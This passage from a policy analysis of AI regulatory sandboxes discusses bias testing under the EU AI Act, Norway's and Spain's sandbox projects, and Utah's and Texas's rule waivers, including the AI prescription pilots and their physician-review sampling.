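The software learned from the recruiters' choices and matches them on 95% of the applications. If the sandbox plan defines success as agreement with experienced recruiters, the software passes easily and the authority misses the bias.

An equal opportunity test could also miss the problem. Among the applicants whom recruiters chose, the software recommends 90% in both groups. This looks fair only because the test treats the recruiters' choices as proof of who was suitable. The adverse impact ratio does reveal it, because the software recommends 20% of the minority and 30% of the majority, a ratio of 0.67.

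The table includes the number of people able to do the job, which the start-up would not know. The start-up might therefore argue that the majority applicants were better qualified. To test this, it could remove names and other signs of ethnicity from a sample of applications and have independent assessors judge them again.

To calculate the ratio, the start-up needs to know applicants' ethnicity. Article 59 does not apply, because private recruitment is not one of its public-interest areas. Article 4a may allow the start-up to process the information, but someone still has to ask past applicants for it, and many may not answer. The start-up also needs a legal basis for reusing the applications themselves. If it finds these steps too difficult and the authority does not insist, the bias will go unnoticed at this stage.

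The partners then plan a live test with 500 new applicants, 400 from the majority and 100 from the minority. If everyone took part and the software recommended 30% and 20% as before, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 19 percentage points, which is evidence of a real difference. Requiring consent protects individuals, but it can make a gap between groups harder to prove. If only 300 majority and 50 minority applicants consent, the interval widens to between −2 and 22 points, and the result is inconclusive.

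The people who refuse may also differ from those who agree. Someone with a long career break might refuse because they expect the software to reject them, although the test should include such applicants. Others may agree only because they fear they won't get the job if they refuse. The employer can reduce this pressure by having the start-up collect consent and by not telling recruiters which applicants refused.

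Reversal is also difficult. A recruiter can overrule a recommendation before the interviews, but not after someone else has the job. The safest solution is to run the software without showing recruiters its recommendations. This protects applicants and still shows whom the software would have rejected. However, it cannot show how recruiters behave when they see the recommendations. They might accept every rejection of a minority applicant but give rejected majority applicants a second look.

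If the participants find and correct the bias, the exit report should describe what they did. The AI Act treats breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, so a confirmed case of discrimination would also belong in the report. But future applicants may never see the report, because publishing it requires the start-up's consent.

The bias could also return when the start-up retrains its software on a new employer's decisions. Once the high-risk requirements apply, the start-up will have to monitor its system after selling it, but the draft rules do not require the sandbox authority to check whether the correction lasted.

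### Can every country run a good sandbox?

Ahern argues that authorities need staff who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and that many will struggle to find them. Fintech sandboxes already require a lot of staff time, and they cover only one industry. When she reviewed public information in June 2025, only Spain had an AI Act sandbox in operation. Marcelin, citing her work, notes that 16 countries had not yet communicated their plans.

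The EU has partly addressed this concern. Governments have an extra year, and they are legally required to provide sufficient resources. The Commission can supply technical support and tools, and a small country can join its neighbours' sandbox instead of hiring a full team.

Sharing a sandbox works well for pooling technical expertise but less well for finding discrimination, because the groups at risk differ between countries. Tests in a joint sandbox might show that a recruitment tool treats applicants of Surinamese origin fairly in the Netherlands, but that would be weak evidence of how it treats Roma applicants in Slovakia. Countries that share a sandbox should each contribute local data and someone who knows which groups face discrimination in that country.

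### Companies that choose the mildest authority

Differences between countries could also lead to what Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies apply to the authority they expect to be least demanding. The draft rules would let any company within the scope of the AI Act apply to any national sandbox. Under the Act, participation is also meant to have the same legal effects throughout the EU, so an exit report from a lenient authority would be as useful as one from a strict one. Governments have some reason to be lenient, since many hope their sandbox will attract AI businesses.

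Arguably, a company gains only a limited advantage by choosing a sandbox run by a more lenient authority. The exit report does not certify its system, and market surveillance authorities in other countries can still investigate. Common selection criteria and templates should also reduce the differences between sandboxes. A small start-up will probably care more about whether an authority speaks its language than about whether it has a reputation for leniency.

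The danger is still a prediction, because too few sandboxes have operated for anyone to observe it, and it would be hard to detect. Under Article 57, the Commission and the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate the Act's enforcement, can read an exit report only if the company agrees. A company that chose an authority for its leniency has little reason to agree. The national authorities' annual reports are public, but a summary may not show that one authority routinely accepts weaker bias tests than another. The Commission could require authorities to state in every annual report how many projects compared outcomes between groups, which would not expose any company's secrets.

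### Why a company might stay away

Ahern doubts that the sandboxes offer companies enough. Participants must show officials how their systems work, including faults they might prefer to keep private, and they get neither a waiver nor a certificate. Large companies can pay for legal advice and private testing, or run their own real-world tests under Article 60. Anyone with a simple question can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Allen makes a similar argument for advice offices in finance.

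Protection from fines, the most obvious benefit, is worth least to the small companies that get priority. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the lower figure applies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000. The sandbox does not protect it from compensation claims or the loss of customers, either of which could easily cost it more.

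The protection also has limited value before December 2027, because companies cannot yet be fined for breaking high-risk requirements that do not apply.

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself. There is no outside assessor whose review a sandbox exit report could speed up, so the prospect of a faster assessment will not attract every company. The report could still help if an inspector later asks questions.

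Delays to technical standards make the sandboxes more attractive. If a company follows an official EU standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research, only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Until the others are ready, a sandbox may be the best place to find out what an authority expects. Spain's pilot received 44 applications for 12 places, which suggests some demand.

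Some academics would give the exit report more weight. Ahern cites a proposal by Novelli and colleagues for simpler assessments that build on the evidence from the sandbox. This would avoid duplicate work, but customers could mistake participation for proof of safety, which critics call "risk-washing". If the EU adopts such a benefit, it should cover only the requirements the authority tested. For example, a system should not be presumed free of ethnic bias if the company never compared its results by ethnicity.

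Ahern also suggests requiring participants to carry insurance, so that victims get compensation even if a start-up cannot pay. This would restore part of the balance between sandboxes and liability that Truby and colleagues wanted. The insurance would help a rejected job applicant only if it covered discrimination as well as physical or financial damage.

### No seat for the people affected

The company and the authority agree on the sandbox plan, and Article 57 gives no role in that agreement to the people the system will assess. Job applicants can refuse to take part in a live test but cannot ask for a different one. If the plan compares men and women but ignores disability, a disabled applicant may never learn of the omission.

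Defenders can point to several indirect forms of representation. Data protection authorities must take part where a system uses personal data, and equality authorities may have a claim to do so where discrimination falls within their responsibilities. The Act also allows authorities to involve others, and the introduction to the draft implementing regulation mentions civil society organisations among those they should involve where appropriate.

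These provisions allow participation but do not guarantee it. The binding part of the draft requires authorities to work with research centres, testing facilities and other AI organisations, but not with any group that represents workers, borrowers or patients. An authority that hears only from companies will learn mostly about the companies' problems, and CybeRights (2026), a policy note from a University of Florence project, argues that sandboxes will fulfil their promise only if authorities design them for learning.

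A trade union or disability organisation could comment on a test plan without seeing the recruitment software's code, which should address any objection companies may have about trade secrets. It could ask which groups the test will compare, how many people it will include, and what happens to someone who refuses. National authorities could publish a short summary of each plan and invite comments before the test begins, without waiting for the EU to change the law.

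## What the Norwegian and Spanish AI sandboxes tested

Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority that advised Finterai, publishes an exit report on every project in its AI sandbox, and applicants must agree to this to be admitted. The EU's draft rules would let a company keep its full report private. Datatilsynet admitted its first projects in 2021, so outsiders can now read several years of discussions between the regulator and developers, including what they did about bias.

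*From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) analyses these documents and interviews with three Datatilsynet officials. By the end of 2024 the authority had run 16 projects, most lasting three to six months. A typical project has a half-time manager and two other staff members, such as a lawyer and a technologist, who work through a few agreed questions with the participant. The first two rounds drew 46 applications for eight places. At least nine of the 16 projects concerned public services, partly because large public bodies can spare the staff.

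Participants are not exempt from any rules. According to Datatilsynet's *NAV* page, the conclusions are not binding decisions or prior approval, and participants may ignore the advice. Many of the systems were at an early stage, so the projects often tested legal arguments more than software.

### NAV's forecast of sick leave

NAV, Norway's welfare agency, joined the sandbox with a tool that was almost ready. When someone has been on sick leave for 26 weeks, NAV must hold a meeting with that person, the employer and usually the doctor, unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. NAV has to decide in week 17 whether to hold the meeting, so it must predict who will still be absent nine weeks later. It suspected it was holding too many meetings, and it built a machine-learning model to predict how long each absence would last.

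Datatilsynet's exit report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), describes what the NAV adviser would see. An early design showed the prediction with three factors pointing to a longer absence and three pointing to a shorter one. It also showed whether the employer and the employee thought a meeting was needed. The adviser would then decide whether to hold one.

NAV wanted to train the model on records of people who had been on sick leave, including their diagnoses, earlier absences and free text from their sick notes. A public body needs a basis in national law to process such sensitive data, and the law must be clear enough for people to foresee how the state will use their information. Norway's National Insurance Act lets NAV use a person's data to decide whether that person needs a meeting. Datatilsynet doubted that the Act also lets NAV use the health records of people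 who have long since recovered to build a tool for handling other people's cases.

Datatilsynet thought NAV could have a legal basis for using the finished model to support advisers' decisions, but only if NAV had developed it lawfully. The legal doubt about training the model therefore held up the whole project. Datatilsynet advised that NAV would need a clear new law to develop the model further, and it wanted a full legislative process with public consultation.

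According to Paul and Åm, Datatilsynet also found the legal basis for training too weak in a project by a group of education bodies on software that tracks pupils' progress. It reached a similar view of PrevBOT, a police college project to detect adults who groom children in online chats. In both projects, as in NAV's, the laws allow officials to use data for individual cases but do not mention training a model.

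### How NAV looked for bias

NAV's method compared the model's results across groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age and diagnosis. NAV considered a missed meeting a more serious error than an unnecessary one, because the law makes the meeting the default. Datatilsynet brought in the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud to discuss which groups to protect. The exit report warns that combinations of characteristics can produce disadvantages that comparing one characteristic at a time would miss. It also suggests adding groups such as carers, people with addictions and people on low incomes.

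NAV took a more serious approach to fairness than the FCA required in its original sandbox. The exit report describes how NAV planned to look for bias, but it gives no error rate for any group, so readers don't learn whether NAV found any.

Datatilsynet also pointed out that the model predicts how long someone will be absent, not whether that person needs a meeting. A pregnant employee, for example, may be absent for a long time even though a meeting would obviously be pointless. Comparing error rates might not reveal this problem.

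Suppose 1,000 pregnant employees and 1,000 others are on sick leave in week 17. The model correctly identifies everyone who will still be absent in week 26, which is 800 of the pregnant employees and 500 of the others. Of these, 200 pregnant employees and 400 others need a meeting. If advisers follow the predictions, they will call 600 pregnant employees and 100 others to unnecessary meetings. Yet the model would get a perfect accuracy score for both groups. These figures are invented, but any model that predicts a convenient substitute for what officials need to know can fail in this way.

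Checking for bias also raised a privacy question. NAV could compare groups more easily if the model already used the relevant information. To check a characteristic the model did not use, NAV would have to process new personal data, which would require its own legal assessment. Anonymised or synthetic data might help, but the participants did not examine that option in depth.

They also did not settle how large a gap between groups NAV could accept. Datatilsynet thought discrimination law hardly allows anyone to set a tolerated percentage. It also pointed out that advisers make thousands of these assessments every day without anyone measuring how fair they are. A model makes unfairness easier to measure, so it can look worse than the advisers because nobody has counted the advisers' errors.

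### Which decisions could NAV automate?

NAV hoped eventually to send meeting invitations without involving an adviser. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An invitation obliges the person to attend, and someone who doesn't could, in the worst case, lose their sickness benefit. A person who isn't invited has no new duty and can still ask for a meeting. Datatilsynet therefore thought the restriction might cover decisions to call a meeting but not decisions to skip one.

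This distinction follows the law's concern with burdens on individuals, but it fits badly with how NAV itself ranks errors. NAV would keep an adviser for decisions where a mistake wastes an hour or two, but not for those where a mistake could leave someone without help. Datatilsynet recognised that not everyone on sick leave has the energy to ask for a meeting, and it made its view conditional on people having a real right to ask for one.

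Keeping an adviser does not guarantee a human decision either, because a busy or new adviser may accept whatever the model recommends. Datatilsynet recommended training, checks on whether decisions have become automatic in practice, and explanations that advisers can use in a hurry. For example, NAV could not show an adviser how 100 variables had affected a prediction, so it would have to group them and select the most important.

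### After the exit report

NAV's project produced a clear recommendation, but Paul and Åm found no apparent follow-up by the time they wrote. This surprised the officials they interviewed, given NAV's size and political influence. One official said of the sandbox in general that "when we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project".

Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, found in *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (2024) that fewer than half of about 200 state bodies had any experience with AI, and that state bodies still had a great need for clarity on legal questions.

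In March 2026, four years after the exit report, the labour minister told parliament that work had begun on a law to let NAV prioritise people on sick leave according to need. The minister's letter, Arbeids- og inkluderingsdepartementet's *Representantforslag 125 S (2025-2026) om å kutte sykefravær, ikke sykelønn* (2026), describes a system for identifying those people as a central part of the work. It refers to new technology, an agreement on reducing sick leave, and the strain that fixed deadlines put on NAV, but does not mention the sandbox or the old model. The sandbox may have influenced the law, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

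In its project, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology gave 15 users access to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that could search every document and email those users could open. If a student had emailed to request special exam arrangements because of an illness, Copilot would have had access to that health information. The university decided not to deploy it fully. The project would count as a failure if sandboxes were judged by the number of successful launches, but the decision probably protected students' privacy.

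### A hospital model for heart failure

The project with Akershus University Hospital (Ahus) focused mainly on discrimination. The hospital was developing a model to help doctors detect heart failure by analysing electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* summarises the question as whether it is unjust for such a tool to diagnose one type of patient better than others. The equality ombud took part in this project too.

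Ranjbar, Skolt and other staff from the hospital, Datatilsynet and the ombud describe the work in a short paper in *Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They found that data protection law requires fairness without defining it. Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act was more useful to the developers because it names 12 protected grounds, including gender, ethnicity and age, from which they can work out which groups to compare.

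The participants identified four ways bias could arise. The health service may already treat groups differently, so that a model trained on doctors' past diagnoses repeats their mistakes. The hospital may collect unrepresentative data. Developers may make poor choices when they design or install the model, and clinicians may misuse it. To reduce these risks, the participants considered checking the data, monitoring the model and retraining it if needed, and training clinicians.

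They judged the risk of bias in this model to be low. However, Ranjbar and colleagues give no error rates by group, so readers cannot check this expert judgment against the paper. They acknowledge that information about protected characteristics is generally unavailable and that collecting it may conflict with other rules.

The paper also suggests that regulators may consider the whole course of treatment when they assess fairness. A biased algorithm might still count as fair if all patients receive the same treatment in the end. Suppose the model detects 90 of 100 heart failure cases in men but only 75 of 100 in women. The gap may do no harm if doctors send everyone with symptoms for an ultrasound regardless of the model's result. But if they start skipping the ultrasound for patients the model has cleared, 25 women and 10 men could go undiagnosed.

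This is a sensible approach to a medical tool, but it makes the test harder. The hospital would have to study how doctors behave once they have the model, not just run it on old ECGs. Otherwise a developer could excuse a known gap by assuming that doctors will correct it. It is unclear whether Ahus has since started using the model routinely.

### Was the Norwegian programme worth it?

Datatilsynet commissioned the consultancy Agenda Kaupang to evaluate its AI sandbox. *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023) relied on interviews and project documents. Participants were very positive, and the consultants thought participants were unlikely to have gained the same benefits elsewhere. The effect on organisations outside the sandbox was harder to measure, and interviewees thought it could have been greater.

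The consultants criticised the technical side of the programme and wanted Datatilsynet to bring in more technological expertise and write reports detailed enough for developers to apply. They also said Datatilsynet took too long to approve exit reports and should consider how to follow up when a project shows that new rules are needed. They did not assess whether the sandbox was good value for money, and nobody compared participants with similar organisations that stayed out.

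The sandbox used staff who could otherwise have been enforcing the law. Its budget rose from 3 million kroner in 2020 to 9.2 million in 2022. Datatilsynet had only 68 staff in 2023, when it received more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. One official told Paul and Åm how hard it was to put off enforcement to run the sandbox.

The same study identifies a conflict of roles. One official who worked on the NAV case described pressing the ministry for legal changes when the law stood in the way of innovation. That is an odd position for an authority that enforces data protection law, and it resembles the capture Allen fears. But Datatilsynet also publicly told NAV and the police college that their legal basis was inadequate, which a captured regulator would be unlikely to do. A stronger criticism is that its mandate led it to give privacy much more attention than discrimination.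 Paul and Åm name only NAV and the hospital as projects where discrimination featured.

### Spain's pilot for the AI Act

Spain designed its sandbox around the AI Act before the Act was final. Royal Decree 817/2023, adopted in November 2023, set up a controlled environment where companies and public bodies could try to meet the requirements in the Commission's proposal. The government could use it to find out how hard the rules were to follow before they became binding.

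The decree opened the pilot to high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Its selection criteria included innovation, social impact, transparency and system maturity, and officials also sought a variety of high-risk uses. The 12 systems they chose came from fields such as biometrics, employment, essential services, critical infrastructure, machinery and diagnostic tests. These systems cover far more of the AI Act than Norway's projects do, and a biased system in employment can deprive people of a job.

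Once admitted, participants received guidance, worked on meeting the requirements, assessed their own compliance, and planned how to monitor their systems after launch. The AI Act will require self-assessment for most high-risk systems, so this was realistic practice. But a participant could overlook a bias in its own system unless officials checked the underlying results.

In December 2025 Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published 16 non-binding guides that drew on the pilot. They include separate guides on data governance and human oversight, and others on subjects such as risk management, accuracy and technical documentation. The guidance follows the Act's requirements that training data be relevant, sufficiently representative and checked for bias, and that the person overseeing a system understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and be able to override or stop it.

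Any company can use the guides, which reduces the advantage of the 12 that took part. But the guides are general, so the public cannot learn from them how each system performed. Norway's exit reports describe what a named organisation wanted to do and where the authority disagreed. Spain does not appear to have published anything similar for its 12 systems, so an outsider cannot tell whether a recruitment tool's results differed between groups, or whether its developer fixed the problem.

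### Turning a legal duty into a test

Neither programme has published a set of bias measurements that another authority could repeat. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), by Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues in Luxembourg, proposes a way to produce them. It divides the work of an AI Act sandbox into 29 activities and distinguishes between controls and tests. Controls are safeguards a company should have in place, such as a risk management procedure, and officials can check them largely by reading documents. Tests measure how the system behaves, and technical experts run them or guide the company in doing so.

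A test begins with an objective, such as avoiding discrimination. The experts choose a type of test, link it to a recognised standard or method, set up the data and software, run the test and report the results. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company has a street camera that warns of dangerous behaviour at junctions. Experts turn the demand for "absence of discriminatory behaviour" into a fairness audit with specified data, measures and software.

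Applied to NAV's model, the method might produce tests like these:

| Objective | Possible test | What the result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No discrimination | Compare how often the model misses a necessary meeting in each group | How large a gap the law allows |
| Accuracy | Compare predicted and actual length of absence | Whether length is a good guide to need |
| Human oversight | Give advisers some deliberately wrong predictions and count how many they correct | Whether they are as careful on a busy day |
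| Clear explanations | Ask people on sick leave to explain why NAV did not call a meeting | Whether the explanation reflects how the model works |

The first test is also hard to run, because if NAV does not call a meeting, nobody may ever find out whether one would have helped. Experts could review a sample of cases without seeing the prediction, but they would sometimes disagree with each other.

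Buscemi and colleagues propose an open-source tool, the Sandbox Configurator, to avoid building every test from scratch. Participants would specify what they want to test, and the tool would assemble an environment from a catalogue of existing tests and data sets. A register would list experts qualified to run them. The tool would also produce reports and keep a log that nobody could alter unnoticed. The same specification should give equivalent results in any country, which could make lenient authorities easier to spot. The paper sets out 15 requirements for such an environment but reports no results from a real sandbox.

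The researchers accept that software cannot decide which questions to ask or how much weight to give the answers. One of their examples illustrates this, apparently by accident. A start-up enters a sandbox with an emotion recognition system that it is piloting for recruitment and other uses. The authority treats the system as high-risk, reviews the company's controls, finds minor problems and approves a live trial. However, the AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines apply this ban to job candidates, so no fairness score would make the recruitment use lawful.

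### Entry criteria, realistic trials and later audits

Novelli and colleagues would let companies reuse sandbox evidence in later assessments, and they also call for clear entry criteria, realistic trials and audits after exit. Norway and Spain both have fairly clear entry criteria. Spain set its criteria by decree. Norway's Datatilsynet publishes its own, which include public benefit, and prefers questions whose answers will help other organisations. It also rejects clearly illegal projects and very harmful ones with little public value, but it has not fully explained the thresholds it uses.

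Norway does less well on realism. Datatilsynet prefers to discuss systems before anyone depends on them, which protects the public but gives little evidence of how the systems will perform. NAV could have learned more by running its model alongside its advisers without showing them the predictions, but doubt about its legal basis was an obstacle even to this fairly harmless trial. Spain's participants worked on real products and requirements, but without results for each system, outsiders cannot judge how realistic the trials were.

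Audits after projects leave the sandbox are the weakest point. Datatilsynet has no routine for returning to finished projects, and Spain's model relies largely on companies to monitor themselves. An audit could be simple. If Ahus puts its model into use, a reviewer could return after a year and compare missed diagnoses by patients' sex and age, which hospitals normally record.

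## AI sandboxes that waive rules in the United States

Utah officials can waive an obstructive state rule for one company while it tests its product, whereas Datatilsynet advised NAV to seek a new law when Norwegian law stood in the way of its model. Such waivers are the main attraction of American sandboxes, most of which are run by individual states. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, Ryan Nabil (2024) of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, counts at least 11 state governments that had opened sandboxes for fintech or other fields. Nabil supports the idea but concedes that many American schemes have struggled to attract applicants and to turn their findings into wider reforms.

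### Utah's agreements with companies

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office signs "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which change or suspend a state rule for one company. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that normally enforces the rule must sign too. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by up to 12 months each time. Companies in any regulated field can apply, but the office has concentrated on medicine, where the rules are especially strict.

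The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. This gives Utah more control than the CFPB had over Upstart, which kept lending after it gave up its no-action letter, because its loans were lawful without one. An AI that prescribes drugs in Utah, by contrast, has to stop when the agreement ends, because the state reserves prescribing for licensed professionals.

### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor's visit

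Utah's first medical pilot lets AI from the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The AI checks for side effects, drug interactions and allergies, and asks whether the drug still works. It can then approve a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or pass the case to a physician. It may not change a dose, start a new treatment or handle controlled substances. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4 a renewal.

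The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. The state's licensing division agrees not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice and not to enforce certain telehealth rules. For example, the AI does not have to keep medical records and make them available to patients, as a telehealth provider normally must. A patient who later wanted to prove a mistake might need those records.

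The division also agrees not to discipline physicians merely because their names appear on the AI's renewals, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that a physician is accountable for every order and that the licensing standards for clinicians are "untouched". The division has given up part of its power to discipline these physicians, although a patient could still sue them.

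In return, Doctronic must send the office monthly reports and notify it of complaints and any harm the company learns of. Before a renewal, the company must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the state. The required disclosures do not mention that the service is a test or that the state has suspended some of its rules.

The argument for the waiver is that it could improve access to care. Doctronic noted in its application that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped the trial would show where AI can reduce costs and improve access in low-risk care.

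Doctronic's evidence of safety was less convincing. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its AI chose the same treatment plan as the clinician in 99.2% of cases. But the company's founders co-wrote the study, and choosing urgent-care treatment is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years.

### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and patients who go without one may stay on an outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years. Perrone (2026) reported in July, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that other doctors also had doubts.

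The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explained that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In the second phase, a physician would review renewals soon after the AI issued them, and in the third, a physician would review only a random sample. State officials offered to show the board how often the AI and the physicians agreed.

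This answered the board's immediate safety concern but not its argument about reassessment. A reviewing physician who relies on the information the AI collected can easily agree with it, even if both have missed something. If a patient's kidneys are failing and nobody has ordered a blood test, the agreement rate will not show the problem. The state's requirement for periodic clinician visits is a better safeguard, as long as the visits are frequent enough for the drug.

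The office has since tightened the terms. Originally, the AI could move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total, an average of little more than one for each of the almost 200 drugs on the list. It now needs 250 renewals within each group of drugs. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The board now has a working group that comments on new proposals before the office approves them.

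According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the incidents reported so far have ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These reports are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how safe the later phases will be, when a physician will no longer catch mistakes before the patient gets the drug. It is unclear whether the office extended the agreement when its first year ended in October 2026.

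### Nolla's new prescriptions for acne

Utah expanded its programme that same month. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. One company, Nolla Health, received permission for its AI to diagnose acne and issue new prescriptions, which Doctronic's AI is not allowed to do.

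The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

Human oversight loosens in three stages. The office's description of pilots like Nolla's differs from the press account:

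| Stage | Bruce's report on Nolla | The office's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review decisions afterwards, every week |
| 3 | A physician checks a weekly sample | Physicians check at least 10% of cases every month |

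The office says the AI must agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases to leave the first stage. It must also never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment. The office wants to see this over "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. If a severe adverse event occurs at any stage, physicians must go back to reviewing every prescription.

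### What the reviews can detect

Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with 1% of patients, and physicians recognise every mistake they see. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no mistakes among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table also shows a rarer error, which affects one patient in 1,000:

| Chance that physicians find no mistakes | Error rate of 1% | Error rate of 0.1% |
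|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 37% | 90% |
| First 500 patients | 0.7% | 61% |

The first stage would therefore miss the more common error more than a third of the time. A perfect record is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3% after 100 patients and up to about 0.6% after 500. The first two stages together are a good test for common mistakes but a poor one for rare ones.

The weekly sample is instead meant to detect whether the AI gets worse. Suppose the AI treats 200 new patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and an update raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. Over the next four weeks, about 24 of the 800 new patients would get a wrong prescription, and the physician would expect to see two or three of those.

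The office might treat three or more mistakes in four weeks as an alarm, because at the old error rate this would happen only about 5% of the time. But at the new rate, the sample would contain that many only 43% of the time, so the first month would probably pass without an alarm. Nolla could reduce this risk by returning to full review for a few weeks after every update.

These figures are optimistic, since a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may accept it too readily. Still, acne is a sensible place to start. The wrong cream may irritate the skin or delay better treatment, but it rarely does lasting harm, and patients can ask to speak to a physician at any time. The same sampling plan would be much harder to defend for a drug where one mistake in 1,000 could be fatal.

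### Results for different patients

Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so a tool that grades acne could be less accurate for patients with dark skin. The 95% threshold might not reveal this. Suppose 50 of the first 500 patients have dark skin, and the physicians disagree with the AI on 20 of them (40%) but on only four of the other 450. Overall agreement is 95.2%, so the AI passes.

The published reporting duties do not call for a comparison of the two groups, which would make such a gap obvious. Doctronic must report how many requests its AI accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. Separate figures for denials are useful because a wrongly refused renewal can also harm a patient. However, the agreement does not require these figures to be broken down by age, sex, ethnicity or language. For pilots like Nolla's, the office lists reports on agreement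 rates, hard stops, referrals to physicians and complaints, but no breakdown by patient group.

The office could fix this without a new law. Doctronic's agreement lets the office request "any other relevant information". The office also uses independent auditors, who examine decision logs with patients' identities removed. The auditors could also compare groups if the logs include the necessary information.

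### Texas's three-year sandbox

Texas has had an AI sandbox since 1 January 2026, when the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect. The state's Department of Information Resources runs the sandbox. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months, and the department can extend the test for good cause. During the test, the company may operate without a state licence or registration it would otherwise need. Neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish the company for breaking a rule that the state has waived.

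To join, a company must describe its system, assess its likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it would limit any harm. It needs approval from the department and from any other agency whose rules are involved. Once admitted, it must report every quarter on the system's performance, on how it is reducing risks, and on feedback from consumers and others affected. The Act does not require it to report performance by group.

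Texas cannot waive federal law or the Act's own bans on practices such as building AI to encourage suicide or violence, or to discriminate unlawfully. The Act does not bar waivers of the state's other consumer and civil rights laws, so the safeguards that remain depend largely on which waivers officials approve.

The ban on discrimination is also narrow, because it covers only intentional discrimination. Under the Act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent. The biased recruitment software in the invented EU example would not break this ban unless someone could show that the developer meant to disadvantage the minority. Rejected applicants could still bring a disparate impact claim under federal employment law, but they would first have to discover the disparity.

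The Act gives a developer little reason to look for such a gap. A developer that found one and kept using the same model might worry that its knowledge would count as evidence of intent. Texas could remove this disincentive by requiring every quarterly report to compare groups and promising not to penalise a company that reports a gap and corrects it promptly.

### Two bills in Congress

States cannot suspend federal rules, so some members of Congress want a federal sandbox. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers of federal regulations for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy.

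A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would forward the request to each agency whose rules were involved. The agencies would weigh the benefits against risks to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices. If an agency missed its deadline, the bill would treat it as having no objection. A company could appeal a refusal to the White House office. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times.

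The second bill, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, is narrower. It would set up an AI innovation lab at each federal financial regulator. A bank or other regulated firm could propose an AI project and an alternative way to comply with a regulation that impeded the project. If the regulator approved, it would hold the firm to the alternative instead of the original regulation. Like the optional RegTech channels that Barefoot proposed, this arrangement works only if the alternative serves the whole purpose of the original regulation.

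Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Do waivers let companies escape the law?

The consumer group Public Citizen opposes sandboxes for fintech and AI, and urges Congress to reject the innovation-lab bill. In a briefing for the group in *Fact Sheet*, Skerry calls a sandbox "a convenient mechanism for evading compliance" with laws on consumer protection, discrimination and fraud. The briefing relies heavily on Allen's research, including her argument about regulatory capture, so it adds little independent evidence.

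Supporters reply that conditions, disclosure and the threat of revocation protect the public. Nabil stresses that companies operate under close supervision and for a limited time. Nabil also argues that regulators can see for themselves how a rule affects businesses and consumers, and then improve it for everyone.

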